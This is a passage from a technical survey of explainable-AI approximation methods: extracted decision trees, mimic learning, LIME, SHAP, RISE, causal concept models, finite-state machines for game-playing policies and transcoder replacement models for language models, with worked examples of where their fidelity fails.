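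Like TREPAN, Bastani and colleagues' algorithm generates new inputs for each leaf it might split. An older method, born-again trees, drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that did not reach the leaf. If one input in a thousand reaches the leaf, 1,000 useful queries take about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues chose a form of cluster for which they could calculate the distribution inside any leaf, so their algorithm draws every query directly from that leaf.

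They also proved that as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges on the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited queries. This is a guarantee about stability, not about whether the tree agrees with the black box or is the best tree of its size. In practice, when they extracted ten trees from one black box with 20,000 samples per split, an average of 67 per cent of the corresponding tests in any two trees were identical, compared with 25 per cent for born-again trees. Two runs of the algorithm would therefore still give noticeably different explanations of the same model.

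The method had higher fidelity than CART, another standard tree algorithm, in all 12 tabulated comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Fidelity was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed cases. In approximating a random forest, the method scored 0.900 to CART's 0.818 on prostate cancer data, but only 0.970 to 0.967 on skin disease data.

The best argument for the method is a fault it exposed in a random forest for predicting diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted tree rated people as low-risk if they had one of several diagnoses with no known connection to diabetes, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The researchers then confirmed the effect in both the data and the forest. A hospital that relied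 on the forest could have withdrawn preventive care from patients who particularly needed it.

Because this fault affected only one subgroup, a ranking of features by importance would have missed it. None of the features in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so the case shows that a surrogate can help find what is wrong with a bad model.

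### Mimic learning at Texas A&M

*XFake* (Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, 2019) describes a fake-news detector with three components, one of which uses the Texas A&M team's mimic learning to judge a news item by attributes such as its speaker, subject and context. A deep network, the teacher, learns from items that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated. A student made up of 80 decision trees then learns from the teacher's soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Soft labels carry more information because they show how certain the teacher's prediction is. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 both mean "fake", but 0.55 is close to an even chance.

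The component correctly classified 67.1 per cent of validation items, in a dataset split evenly between true and false. Yang and colleagues did not report how often the student agreed with the teacher, so their results don't show how good a surrogate it was. Gunning and Aha described mimic learning as leaving the predictions to the deep model, but in XFake the student appears to make them itself. If so, the trees replace the network, and the missing agreement rate may matter less because users can read the model that made the predictions.

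A model made of 80 trees is also hard to call readable, because a user would have to trace 80 paths to follow its reasoning about one news item. The interface lets users do this, but it also summarises the trees by scoring how much each attribute mattered, and most people would probably look only at the scores.

### Logic rules from a preference network

Fossemò and colleagues used a different class of readable model and got much lower fidelity. They asked 54 people to rank Italian recipes and trained a neural network for each person to predict which of two recipes that person would prefer, or whether the preference was uncertain. For the ten most accurate networks, they drew random pairs of recipes, recorded the network's predictions and passed them to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. ILASP produced a short list of preferences with priorities. A typical list ranks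 recipes higher for vegetables, meat and difficulty, and lower for stewing and, in first courses, dairy.

Few surrogates are easier to read than these rules, but their average fidelity was only 65 to 74 per cent, depending on the set-up. Precision (how often the network agreed when the rules gave a particular answer) and recall (the share of the network's answers of that kind that the rules reproduced) were generally below 50 per cent. The paper notes that the scarcity of uncertain pairs lowers accuracy-style scores less, because they also count true negatives, so the fidelity figures probably overstate how well the rules match the network.

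More queries did not reliably improve fidelity. With the full set of features, fidelity was 72 per cent after 105 pairs but 65 per cent after 190, and the larger set took about six hours to process. Fossemò and colleagues found that the 190 pairs happened to resemble the network's training data less closely, and suspect that the network's outputs were less consistent for unfamiliar pairs. Compressing the features into ten combined ones before learning cut the time to 25 seconds and raised fidelity to 69 per cent.

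The low scores may reflect ILASP's limits and not that the networks were too complicated for a short list of rules. ILASP was given only 12 broad groups of ingredients, while the networks were given 36 narrower ones. It could use at most five rules, and it learned from no more than 190 queries in total, while TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases for every test. A better search over a slightly richer set of rules might have scored much higher.

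### A function that no small tree can approximate

For some functions, a better search would make no difference. The parity of *n* binary inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If a tree tests fewer than *n* inputs on the path to a leaf, flipping an untested input changes the parity but leads to the same leaf. Half the combinations of inputs that reach the leaf therefore have parity 1 and half have parity 0, so the leaf's answer is right for half of them.

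On uniform queries, every tree of depth below *n* therefore has a fidelity of exactly 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. An exact tree has to test every input on every path, which requires 2*ⁿ* leaves. For *n* = 20 that is 1,048,576 leaves, and a tree with 19 levels and half a million leaves would still do no better than chance.

Greedy algorithms also have no basis for choosing the first test, since no single test reduces the impurity. The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues stops when no split gives a gain, so with enough samples it would return a single leaf.

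Still, parity is complicated only relative to a particular class of models. It can be described in a few words, as whether the number of ones is odd. Even a tree could compute it with 20 tests if each checked whether at least *m* of the 20 inputs are 1, with a different *m* for each test, because together the tests determine the count. TREPAN has tests of this form but would not find that tree, because it restricts the reuse of a feature on the same path and its search would find no improvement until a test included all 20 inputs. Low fidelity may therefore mean that the black box is hard to summarise, or just that the investigator picked the wrong class of summaries.

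### Whether trained models are compressible

Parity is an extreme case, but most functions are nearly as hard to fit with a small tree. There are so many more functions of 20 binary inputs than small trees that almost all of these functions need more than 100,000 leaves for an exact tree, and more than 70,000 even for 90 per cent fidelity.

Unlike a function picked at random, a trained model has learned from a limited number of examples and gets many new cases right, which it could hardly do without having found some regularity. The usual ways of training a network also struggle with the parity of many inputs, for much the same reason that greedy tree growing does: identifying only some of the relevant inputs does not improve the predictions. The models people train and use are therefore likely to be much more compressible than parity, at least on inputs like those they learned from. There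 is less reason to expect them to behave simply on unfamiliar inputs.

TREPAN's results support this view, with 86 to 96 per cent fidelity using at most 15 tests. Most of Bastani and colleagues' results support it too. But both sets of results come from small networks and forests applied to tables of named features. Craven and Shavlik themselves warned that in some domains only a very large tree would describe a network faithfully.

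Some direct evidence also suggests that compression gets harder as networks grow. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how well simple surrogates matched networks of increasing complexity on five datasets. Linear surrogates lost fidelity quickly, and ordinary decision trees levelled off or got worse once a network had two or three layers. A hybrid of a decision tree and a neural network kept up, but it is harder to read. These surrogates were local, so they only had to match the network around one input. That should be easier than matching it everywhere, so global surrogates of deep networks probably do worse.

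Images and text pose a problem for global surrogates even before fitting, because their raw inputs make poor features for an explanation. A tree that works on pixels, for example, would contain tests such as "is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.6?", which are easy to read but not useful. Global surrogates are therefore most promising for models with a modest number of meaningful features. Rudin thinks a readable model could often replace such models. The heart-disease results give this view some support, because a hospital willing to give up 2.7 points of accuracy could let the extracted tree make the decisions.

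## Approximating a single decision

A small decision tree cannot describe everything a deep image classifier does, but a user such as the intelligence analyst often needs an explanation of only one decision. The surrogate then has to match the black box only on inputs similar to the one in question. A function that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be simple near that input.

Many neural networks are built from neurons that output either the weighted total of their inputs or zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes an exactly linear function within each, as Amoukou and Brunel note in *Regional Explanations* (2026). A linear surrogate could therefore match the network perfectly in a small enough area around almost any input. But the regions can be tiny, and an explanation that holds only for invisible changes to a photograph is of little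 use. Local methods therefore cover a wider neighbourhood, and their results depend heavily on its width.

### LIME

LIME, the method DARPA's call cites, is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose features that a person can read. For text these are the words in the passage. For an image they are super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The black box may use quite different features internally.
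2. Make altered copies of the input by deleting random sets of words or greying out random patches, and record the black box's output for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using no more than *K* features. LIME first selects the features with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

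In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · (*b*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*).

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy, *z* is the text or image given to the black box *b*, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words or patches remain. The squared term is the gap between the two models' outputs. The weight π(*z*) equals exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(*g*) is zero if *g* uses at most *K* features and infinite otherwise. The objective is the same as for a global surrogate, except that the queries are concentrated around one input.

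LIME can expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

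To check that the explanations matched the models, Ribeiro and colleagues also trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words, but the classifiers were sparse linear models and decision trees, which people could have read without LIME. The researchers also acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image.

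### Two words that a linear model gets wrong

Suppose a sentiment model scores text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gives 0.8 to "not bad", 0.3 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.5 to an empty text. Two words give only four versions, so all of them can be queried without sampling.

If all four versions have equal weight, the best linear fit is

0.275 + 0.25 × "not" + 0.05 × "bad",

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit predicts 0.575 for the full phrase instead of 0.8. Its R², the share of the variation in the outputs that it accounts for, is only about 0.24.

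Adding either "not" or "bad" alone to an empty text makes it more negative, but the phrase "not bad" is positive because "not" reverses "bad". A linear model cannot represent this reversal because it adds up separate effects. A user who saw only the two weights would wrongly conclude that "not" makes the text more positive and "bad" hardly matters.

### SHAP

LIME's inventors chose its weights by judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) works out which weights would guarantee certain properties. Its method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added to the text, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time.

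Adding "bad" first lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −0.4. Adding it after "not" raises the output from 0.3 to 0.8, a change of +0.5. The average of these changes is 0.05. For "not", the changes are −0.2 and +0.7, which average 0.25. These averages are the same as the numbers in the equally weighted fit. The two methods always agree when there are two features, but they can differ when there are three or more.

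Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- The scores add up exactly to the difference between the output and a base value. Here 0.25 + 0.05 takes the output from 0.5 to 0.8.
- A feature that is missing from the input scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

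Calculating the scores directly means querying every combination of features, and 20 features have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same answer and can be estimated from a sample of combinations. For a combination that keeps *s* of *M* features, the weight is

(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*)],

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *M*. With four features, a combination that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and one that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. LIME's weights fall steadily as features disappear, whereas these are highest at both ends. They are infinite when all the features or none are present, which forces the fit to be exact in those two cases.

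This regression is called KernelSHAP. A record in a table can't simply omit a feature such as age, so KernelSHAP fills in absent features with values from other records. The base value is then the average output for those records.

Additivity appeals to someone who has to account for a whole decision, because it leaves no part of the difference unassigned. But it guarantees that the approximation matches the model only for the complete input and the base value. The table compares the two fits on all four versions of the phrase.

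| Words present | Sentiment model | Equally weighted fit | SHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.8 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.5 |

SHAP is exact in the first and last rows and wrong by 0.45 in the other two. It predicts the four outputs less accurately than always using their average (R² is about −0.51).

Amoukou and Brunel point out that Shapley values can also hide a feature that matters, because positive and negative changes cancel. If the model had given "not bad" 0.7 instead of 0.8, "bad" would have had a Shapley value of zero, even though adding it raises or lowers the output by 0.4.

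KernelSHAP can also give a non-zero score to a feature that played no part in the decision. Suppose a lender judges homeowners by their income and renters by their savings. A homeowner's savings don't affect the decision, but they will usually get a non-zero score. Some of the combinations leave out home ownership, and when KernelSHAP fills the gap with a renter's record, savings start to matter. Amoukou and Brunel proved that this happens even with independent features and exact calculation, so more queries would not help. Savings would have counted if the applicant had been a renter, but a homeowner who asks why the lender turned her down is unlikely to be asking about that.

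### RISE

The programme's own method of this kind, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), came from Boston University, part of the Berkeley-led team. LIME's image explanations depend on super-pixels, whose borders may not match the regions the classifier uses. *RISE* avoids super-pixels by covering images with random masks.

RISE starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keeps each cell with a probability of one half. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, blurring the edges between cells, and shifts it by a random amount. The black box then classifies the masked image. After *N* masks, the importance of a pixel is

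Σ *b*(image × *Mᵢ*) · *Mᵢ*(pixel) / (*N* · E[*M*]),

where *Mᵢ*(pixel) is how much of that pixel the *i*-th mask lets through, and E[*M*] is the average amount that masks let through. A pixel is important if the classifier's confidence tends to be high when the pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used coarse grids because masking pixels independently would need far more samples and could upset the classifier with tiny, unnatural changes.

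In one RISE example, a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map showed that the network had recognised only the white sheep and had taken the black one for a cow. Turek's 2019 presentation of the programme's results, *Explainable AI*, included an example closer to an analyst's work, in which a network labelled a satellite image 63 per cent solar farm and 23 per cent shopping mall. RISE produced a separate map for each label.

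Like the linear methods, RISE does not capture the reversal. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the blurring, a feature's RISE score is the model's mean output when that feature is present. For the two-word phrase, the scores are 0.55 for "not" and 0.45 for "bad", against an average output of 0.425 over all four versions. The scores exceed this average by 0.125 and 0.025, exactly half the weights in the linear fit, so they contain no more information about the reversal than those weights do.

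On photographs, RISE identified influential pixels somewhat better than LIME. When Petsiuk and colleagues blanked out pixels in order of importance, the classifier's confidence fell faster with RISE's ordering. On one network, RISE's average score was 0.108 and LIME's was 0.122 (lower is better). But RISE used 8,000 queries per image on that network and LIME used 1,000, so some of the advantage may come from the extra queries. RISE's maps were also sometimes noisy, especially when objects varied in size.

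### How much the settings matter

The width of LIME's neighbourhood can greatly change an explanation, though each explanation is correct for its own neighbourhood. In the "not bad" example, "bad" has a weight of 0.05 when all four versions of the phrase count equally. If a version counts half as much for each missing word, the weight of "bad" rises to 0.2 and that of "not" to 0.4. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, "bad" approaches 0.5 and "not" approaches 0.7, which is how much the output falls when that word alone is deleted from the phrase.

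For data in tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient can change sign with the width, so a user might read the same feature as helping or hurting. A very small width can also fail. When Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest's classification of a wine at a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. LIME draws its copies from the whole range of the data whatever the width, so at a very small width almost none of them are close enough to the wine to affect the explanation.

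*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* therefore recommends large widths. LIME's default is 0.75√*n* for *n* features, or about 2.7 for the 13 measurements in the wine data. However, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that this is too wide to be truly local. They measured the typical gap between LIME's predicted probabilities and the black box's, using test points from a neighbourhood of the same width. For a neural network on the wine data, the error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1 and 0.499 at the default. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so the default explanation was close to worthless as an approximation. On breast-cancer data the error reached 0.985.

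Chance also affects the explanations, because LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one breast-cancer case, using 1,000 copies and requesting the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's image maps also often change with the random seed, the number that fixes which samples the computer draws. More queries would help, but *BayLIME* (2020) notes that querying a large model takes up most of the time needed for an explanation, so users have a reason to limit the number.

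With enough samples, explanations can vary little between runs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained 120 of a random forest's predictions of whether people earned over $50,000, based on census data. LIME used 5,000 altered copies per explanation. Between two runs on the same person, the median correlation of the feature rankings was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. But LIME's median R² was only 0.545, and a fifth of its explanations accounted for less than half of the variation in nearby outputs. Similar results across runs are therefore weak evidence that a LIME explanation fits the model.

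Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three age bands. The forest's decision changed for 5.8 per cent of people. For 94 per cent, the decision stayed the same but KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than random variation would normally explain. The three most important features typically stayed the same. This routine choice about data formatting would therefore usually not affect a shortlist of those features, but it would change the figure given to an applicant for how much her age had counted.

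### When methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same decision differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Only one thought the raw scores of different methods were comparable.

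Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use a network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. One test used a neural network that predicted from seven features whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these features were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position in their top 11 less than a tenth of the time. On images, the two black-box methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings of super-pixels.

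Random sampling probably explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilise or far more than earlier work had recommended. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many disagreements arise because the methods calculate different quantities. The methods differ in how they define an absent feature, what they compare the input with, and which changes they count as nearby. On this view, whether "bad" should score 0.05 or 0.5 depends on these choices, so researchers should report them alongside the scores.

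Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They had a short summary of each method and links to the original papers, but this information was usually not enough to help them choose.

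### Surrogates that are not linear

The obvious repair for the sentiment example is to add a term for the two words together:

0.5 − 0.2 × "not" − 0.4 × "bad" + 0.9 × "not" × "bad".

This matches all four outputs and shows the reversal clearly. It is easy to read for two words, but a sentence of 30 different words has 435 pairs, and some effects depend on three or more words.

Anchors show combinations without listing them all. An anchor is a rule whose conditions, when they hold, almost always produce the same answer from the black box. It is a looser version of the sufficient reasons described earlier, which must settle the answer every time. If the sentiment model calls anything above 0.5 positive, a suitable anchor might be "contains both 'not' and 'bad'", since neither word is enough alone. Such a rule is easier to apply than a list of weights, and it is clear which inputs it covers.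 But it doesn't show how much each word contributes, and a decision that depends on many small influences may need a long rule that covers very few other cases. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* adds that anchors can work poorly when the black box's outputs are more complex than a label.

Shrestha and colleagues kept numerical scores but replaced LIME's linear surrogate with one made of straight segments joined at hinges. A hinge term such as max(0, age − 50) lets risk start rising at age 50. Their method, HF-LIME, draws its copies from a ball around the input. Across five datasets and three kinds of black box, its error was on average 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. Much of the gain came from better sampling, since LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits an ordinary linear model, had already cut the error by 47 per cent.

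Shrestha and colleagues say that a hinged model is about as interpretable as a linear one, but they measured only its error. HF-LIME gives each feature one score by adding up the coefficients of all the terms that involve it. The sum doesn't show where the model bends, so a user who reads only the scores misses the detail that made the surrogate more accurate. To see it, she would have to read the hinge terms and any interactions between them.

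## Approximate models built with access to the internals

Two networks can give the same output for every query and still work in different ways. For example, one network might apply the lender's two-out-of-three rule by counting the conditions an applicant meets, while another has three detectors, one for each pair of conditions, and approves anyone who triggers at least one of them. Both approve the same applicants, so a surrogate fitted to their outputs can't reveal the difference. An investigator with access to the internals can find it by switching off the second network's detector for income and home. That network then rejects applicants who have only those two things and treats everyone else as before, whereas no part of the first network has this effect when switched off.

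In DARPA's definition, model induction treats the system as a black box, but two of the programme's teams built approximate models with grey-box access, as Anthropic later did for language models. All three used a network's internal activations without first understanding the whole network. Their methods are less general than black-box ones, because the owner of a proprietary system may refuse access to its internals and researchers must adapt the methods to each type of network.

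### Causal models of an image classifier

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) describe the method Charles River Analytics developed. They point out that anyone with full access to a network already has a causal model of it, made up of its neurons and weights. This model is correct but hard to use. A user learns little from hearing that a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian. If she wants to know how much the pedestrian's head mattered, there may be no neuron that represents heads.

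The team therefore compressed the activations into a smaller set of candidate concepts, using autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Let *a* be the activations of one layer, *c* the encoder, *d* the decoder and *r* the rest of the classifier after that layer. Training reduces two kinds of error:

- **Shallow loss:** |*d*(*c*(*a*)) − *a*|, the total difference between the rebuilt activations and the real ones.
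- **Deep loss:** KL(*r*(*a*) ‖ *r*(*d*(*c*(*a*)))), the difference between the classifier's output probabilities with the real activations and with the rebuilt ones. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match.

Harradon and colleagues gave the deep loss much more weight. This let the autoencoder change details of the activations that did not affect the classification, which left it freer to find readable concepts. A third loss favoured concepts that are active in few places and form smooth patches of the image. The team trained three or four autoencoders for each classifier, starting with the layer nearest the input and inserting each one before training the next.

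The next step was to switch concepts off and see how the classifier's output changed. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" indicates that a variable has been set rather than observed. For a concept that responds to a person's outline, P(pedestrian | outline off) is the probability that the classifier reports a pedestrian in images where the concept is already inactive. Most of those images contain no person, so this probability would be low even if the classifier made no use of outlines. P(pedestrian | do(outline off)) is the probability that it reports a pedestrian when an investigator switches the concept off regardless of the image. Everything earlier in the network stays the same, so any change in the classifier's output is due to the switch.

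Setting individual neurons could produce combinations of activations that no photograph would cause, and the classifier's response to them might be misleading. Harradon and colleagues expected the decoder to turn an altered code back into realistic activations. This is plausible, but deleting a concept entirely may also create a combination that no photograph would.

The researchers ran many images through the network, giving each concept a one-in-ten chance of being switched off. They then averaged each concept's activity over the image, sorted the averages into two levels and fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables leading into it. Here each concept depended on those from the previous autoencoder, and the classifier's answer came last. Averaging made the calculation manageable but discarded position, so the model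 can't distinguish a head on a pair of shoulders from a similar shape in a hedge.

To rank the concepts, the team defined the expected causal effect of a concept *X* on an answer as

Σ P(*X* = *x* | *Z*) · [P(answer | do(*X* = *x*), *Z*′) − P(answer | *Z*′)].

The sum runs over the values *x* that the concept can take. *Z* is everything observed about the case, and *Z*′ is the part of *Z* that is not downstream of *X*. Suppose a concept is on in 75 per cent of images. The classifier reports a pedestrian with probability 0.7 when the investigator switches the concept on and 0.3 when she switches it off, so the weighted average is 0.6. In an image where the concept is on, its effect is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The formula compares the intervention with leaving the network alone, not with the opposite setting. A concept that is on in almost every image will therefore usually score close to zero, even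 if the classifier would fail without it.

In a pedestrian-detection test, a concept that the team identified as a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097. On one image its effect was 0.13, the largest of any concept. A concept identified as feet had an average effect of only 0.0007, which suggests that the classifier did not need feet to detect a pedestrian. RISE could have shown that a region of the image mattered, but not which of the features the network computed from that region was responsible.

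This conclusion depends on the names being right. The training losses reward compact, smooth concepts, but they include no term for what people mean by "feet". A person names each concept after looking at images in which it has a similar pattern of activity. If the "feet" concept responds to some feet and some shadows on the pavement, the low score is weak evidence about feet. The concept with the highest average effect, 0.175, is labelled only "level4_feat6" in the table. Gunning and Aha described the team's system as looking for concepts that users define, which would avoid the naming problem, but in the 2018 paper the autoencoders supplied the concepts.

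Harradon and colleagues also did not report how often the Bayesian network predicted the classifier's answers. Their paper is best read as an early demonstration that researchers can experiment on concepts inside a neural network, and it gives little evidence about how well the resulting model approximates the original.

### State machines for game-playing networks

Researchers at Oregon State University, whose work DARPA filed under "adaptive programs", approximated networks that play games. Such a network is called a policy because it chooses an action in every situation. A recurrent policy also has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at each step. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) suspected that these continuously varying numbers often represent just a few distinct things.

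They tried to express each policy as a Moore machine, which consists of a finite set of states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation. Some functions that require very large decision trees can be expressed as small Moore machines. For example, a tree needs more than a million leaves to compute the parity of 20 inputs, but a machine that reads the inputs one at a time needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

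The conversion takes four steps:

1. Let the policy play, and record its memory and the features it extracts from each screen.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for the memories and one for the features, in which every number in the code must be −1, 0 or +1. Koul and colleagues call these quantized bottleneck networks.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that all information about the memory and the screen passes through the codes. If the score drops, train the altered policy to match the original's action probabilities.
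4. Let the altered policy play, list the codes that occur and record which follows which. Each distinct memory code becomes a state.

A standard algorithm then minimizes the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever inputs follow. Koul and colleagues first tried the method on problems with known answers. One network had learned to recognise strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, a task that requires four states. With 16 numbers in the memory code, the method found 316 states, which minimization reduced to the correct four. With eight numbers, the minimized machine had 115 states and misclassified 4 per cent of strings. A machine can therefore be large because of a poor bottleneck, even when the network is doing something simple.

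In the Atari game Pong, minimization reduced one extracted machine from 383 states to three, one for each available action, and the machine still achieved the maximum score of 21. A given observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state had been, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy reacted to the screen and needed no memory. In Bowling, they found a policy that did not use the screen and repeated a fixed sequence of actions.

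The method worked less well on two of the six games. In Breakout, the original policy scored 773 and the best machine scored 423. The bottlenecks caused this loss before any minimization. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine did not press it. This situation was rare in the recordings, so the autoencoders reproduced it badly. A surrogate can therefore agree with the original at almost every step and still score much lower.

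#### A second look at the machines

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh et al., 2021), Koul and Fern returned to the method with two other researchers at Oregon State and found that the minimized machines were hard to learn from. Minimization had merged situations that people see as quite different. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single state covered both a frame with a ghost close by and a frame with no threat. The algorithm preserves the machine's actions but has no information about which situations a person would group together.

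Danesh and colleagues therefore went back to the large machines and simplified only how they were drawn. For example, they replaced each long run of states that had no branches with a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the screen. One Pong machine had a single decision point, reached once per round, that led to three possible loops.

The machine branched into different loops because the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds. The frames that led to different loops were almost identical, and comparing them highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. Someone who saw this as a heat map would naturally mistake it for evidence that the policy was tracking the ball.

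The researchers tested each branch by removing it, sending the machine down the most common path instead and playing the game again. They kept a removal if it did not reduce the score or, for the control tasks below, reduced it by no more than a set tolerance. They call this functional pruning. The table shows results for one bottleneck size per task.

| Task | States | Decision points | Score | Decision points after pruning | Score after pruning | States after minimization | Score after minimization |
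|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 3,060 | 0 | 3,080 | 9 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 1,820 | 0 | 1,820 | 30 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 500 | 2 | 500 | 3 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 204.9 | 230 | 197.3 | 19 | 147 |

In all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. Each pruned policy was a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen. Koul and colleagues had described a Pong policy that used the screen and needed no memory, but Danesh and colleagues found that a policy of the same kind could play perfectly from memory alone.

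Both descriptions can fit because the games were deterministic. The same actions always produced the same frames, so the screen and the position in the action sequence could each be worked out from the other. The score therefore could not show which of the two the policy relied on. Pruning showed that a policy could win these games and match the original scores without using the screen, but because pruning changes the policy, it could not show what the original relied on. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic game always has a winning fixed sequence, but they had expected the policies to use the screen in some more general way.

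The other two tasks in the table involve chance. In CartPole, the player moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pruned machine for this task is easy to understand. While pushing left, it switches to pushing right once the pole's velocity turns positive. This strategy is sensible, and it depends on the screen-like information.

In Lunar Lander, the player fires thrusters to land a craft. Pruning removed only 19 of the 249 decision points, which suggests that most of them were useful. Minimization produced a much smaller machine but cut the score from 204.9 to 147. With a different bottleneck size, the score fell from 180.4 to 165. Merging equivalent states should not change behaviour, but the machine's table contains only the transitions that occurred in the recordings. A new landing can produce combinations missing from the table, and the merged machine probably handles some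 of these badly.

When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different rounds of play produced mostly separate sets of states, and the method did not yield a readable machine. They suggest that the method may be inadequate, or that the policies may consist of many memorised sequences and match each new screen to the nearest one. If the policies do work by memorisation, the large machine would be accurate and there would be no short explanation to find.

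### Replacement models for language models

Language models are much larger than these policies, and Anthropic's researchers replaced only part of one. A typical language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network of "features". Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

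The replacement had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is still easier to read than the original because training penalises feature activity, so only about 88 features are active per token for the test model and 235 for Haiku. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "say a sport".

When the replacement ran in place of the test model's MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out easy cases, keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. As with any surrogate, the match rate means little unless the query distribution is known, and it can be much higher on narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses existing transcoders to study how models handle stored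 memories, and reports a 98.7 per cent match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

#### What the error terms mean

A replacement model that gives the wrong token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They keep the attention patterns from the original model's run and, at every layer and token, add an error term for the part of the MLP's output that the features don't reproduce. If an MLP's output was 5.0 and the features supply 4.2, the error term is 0.8.

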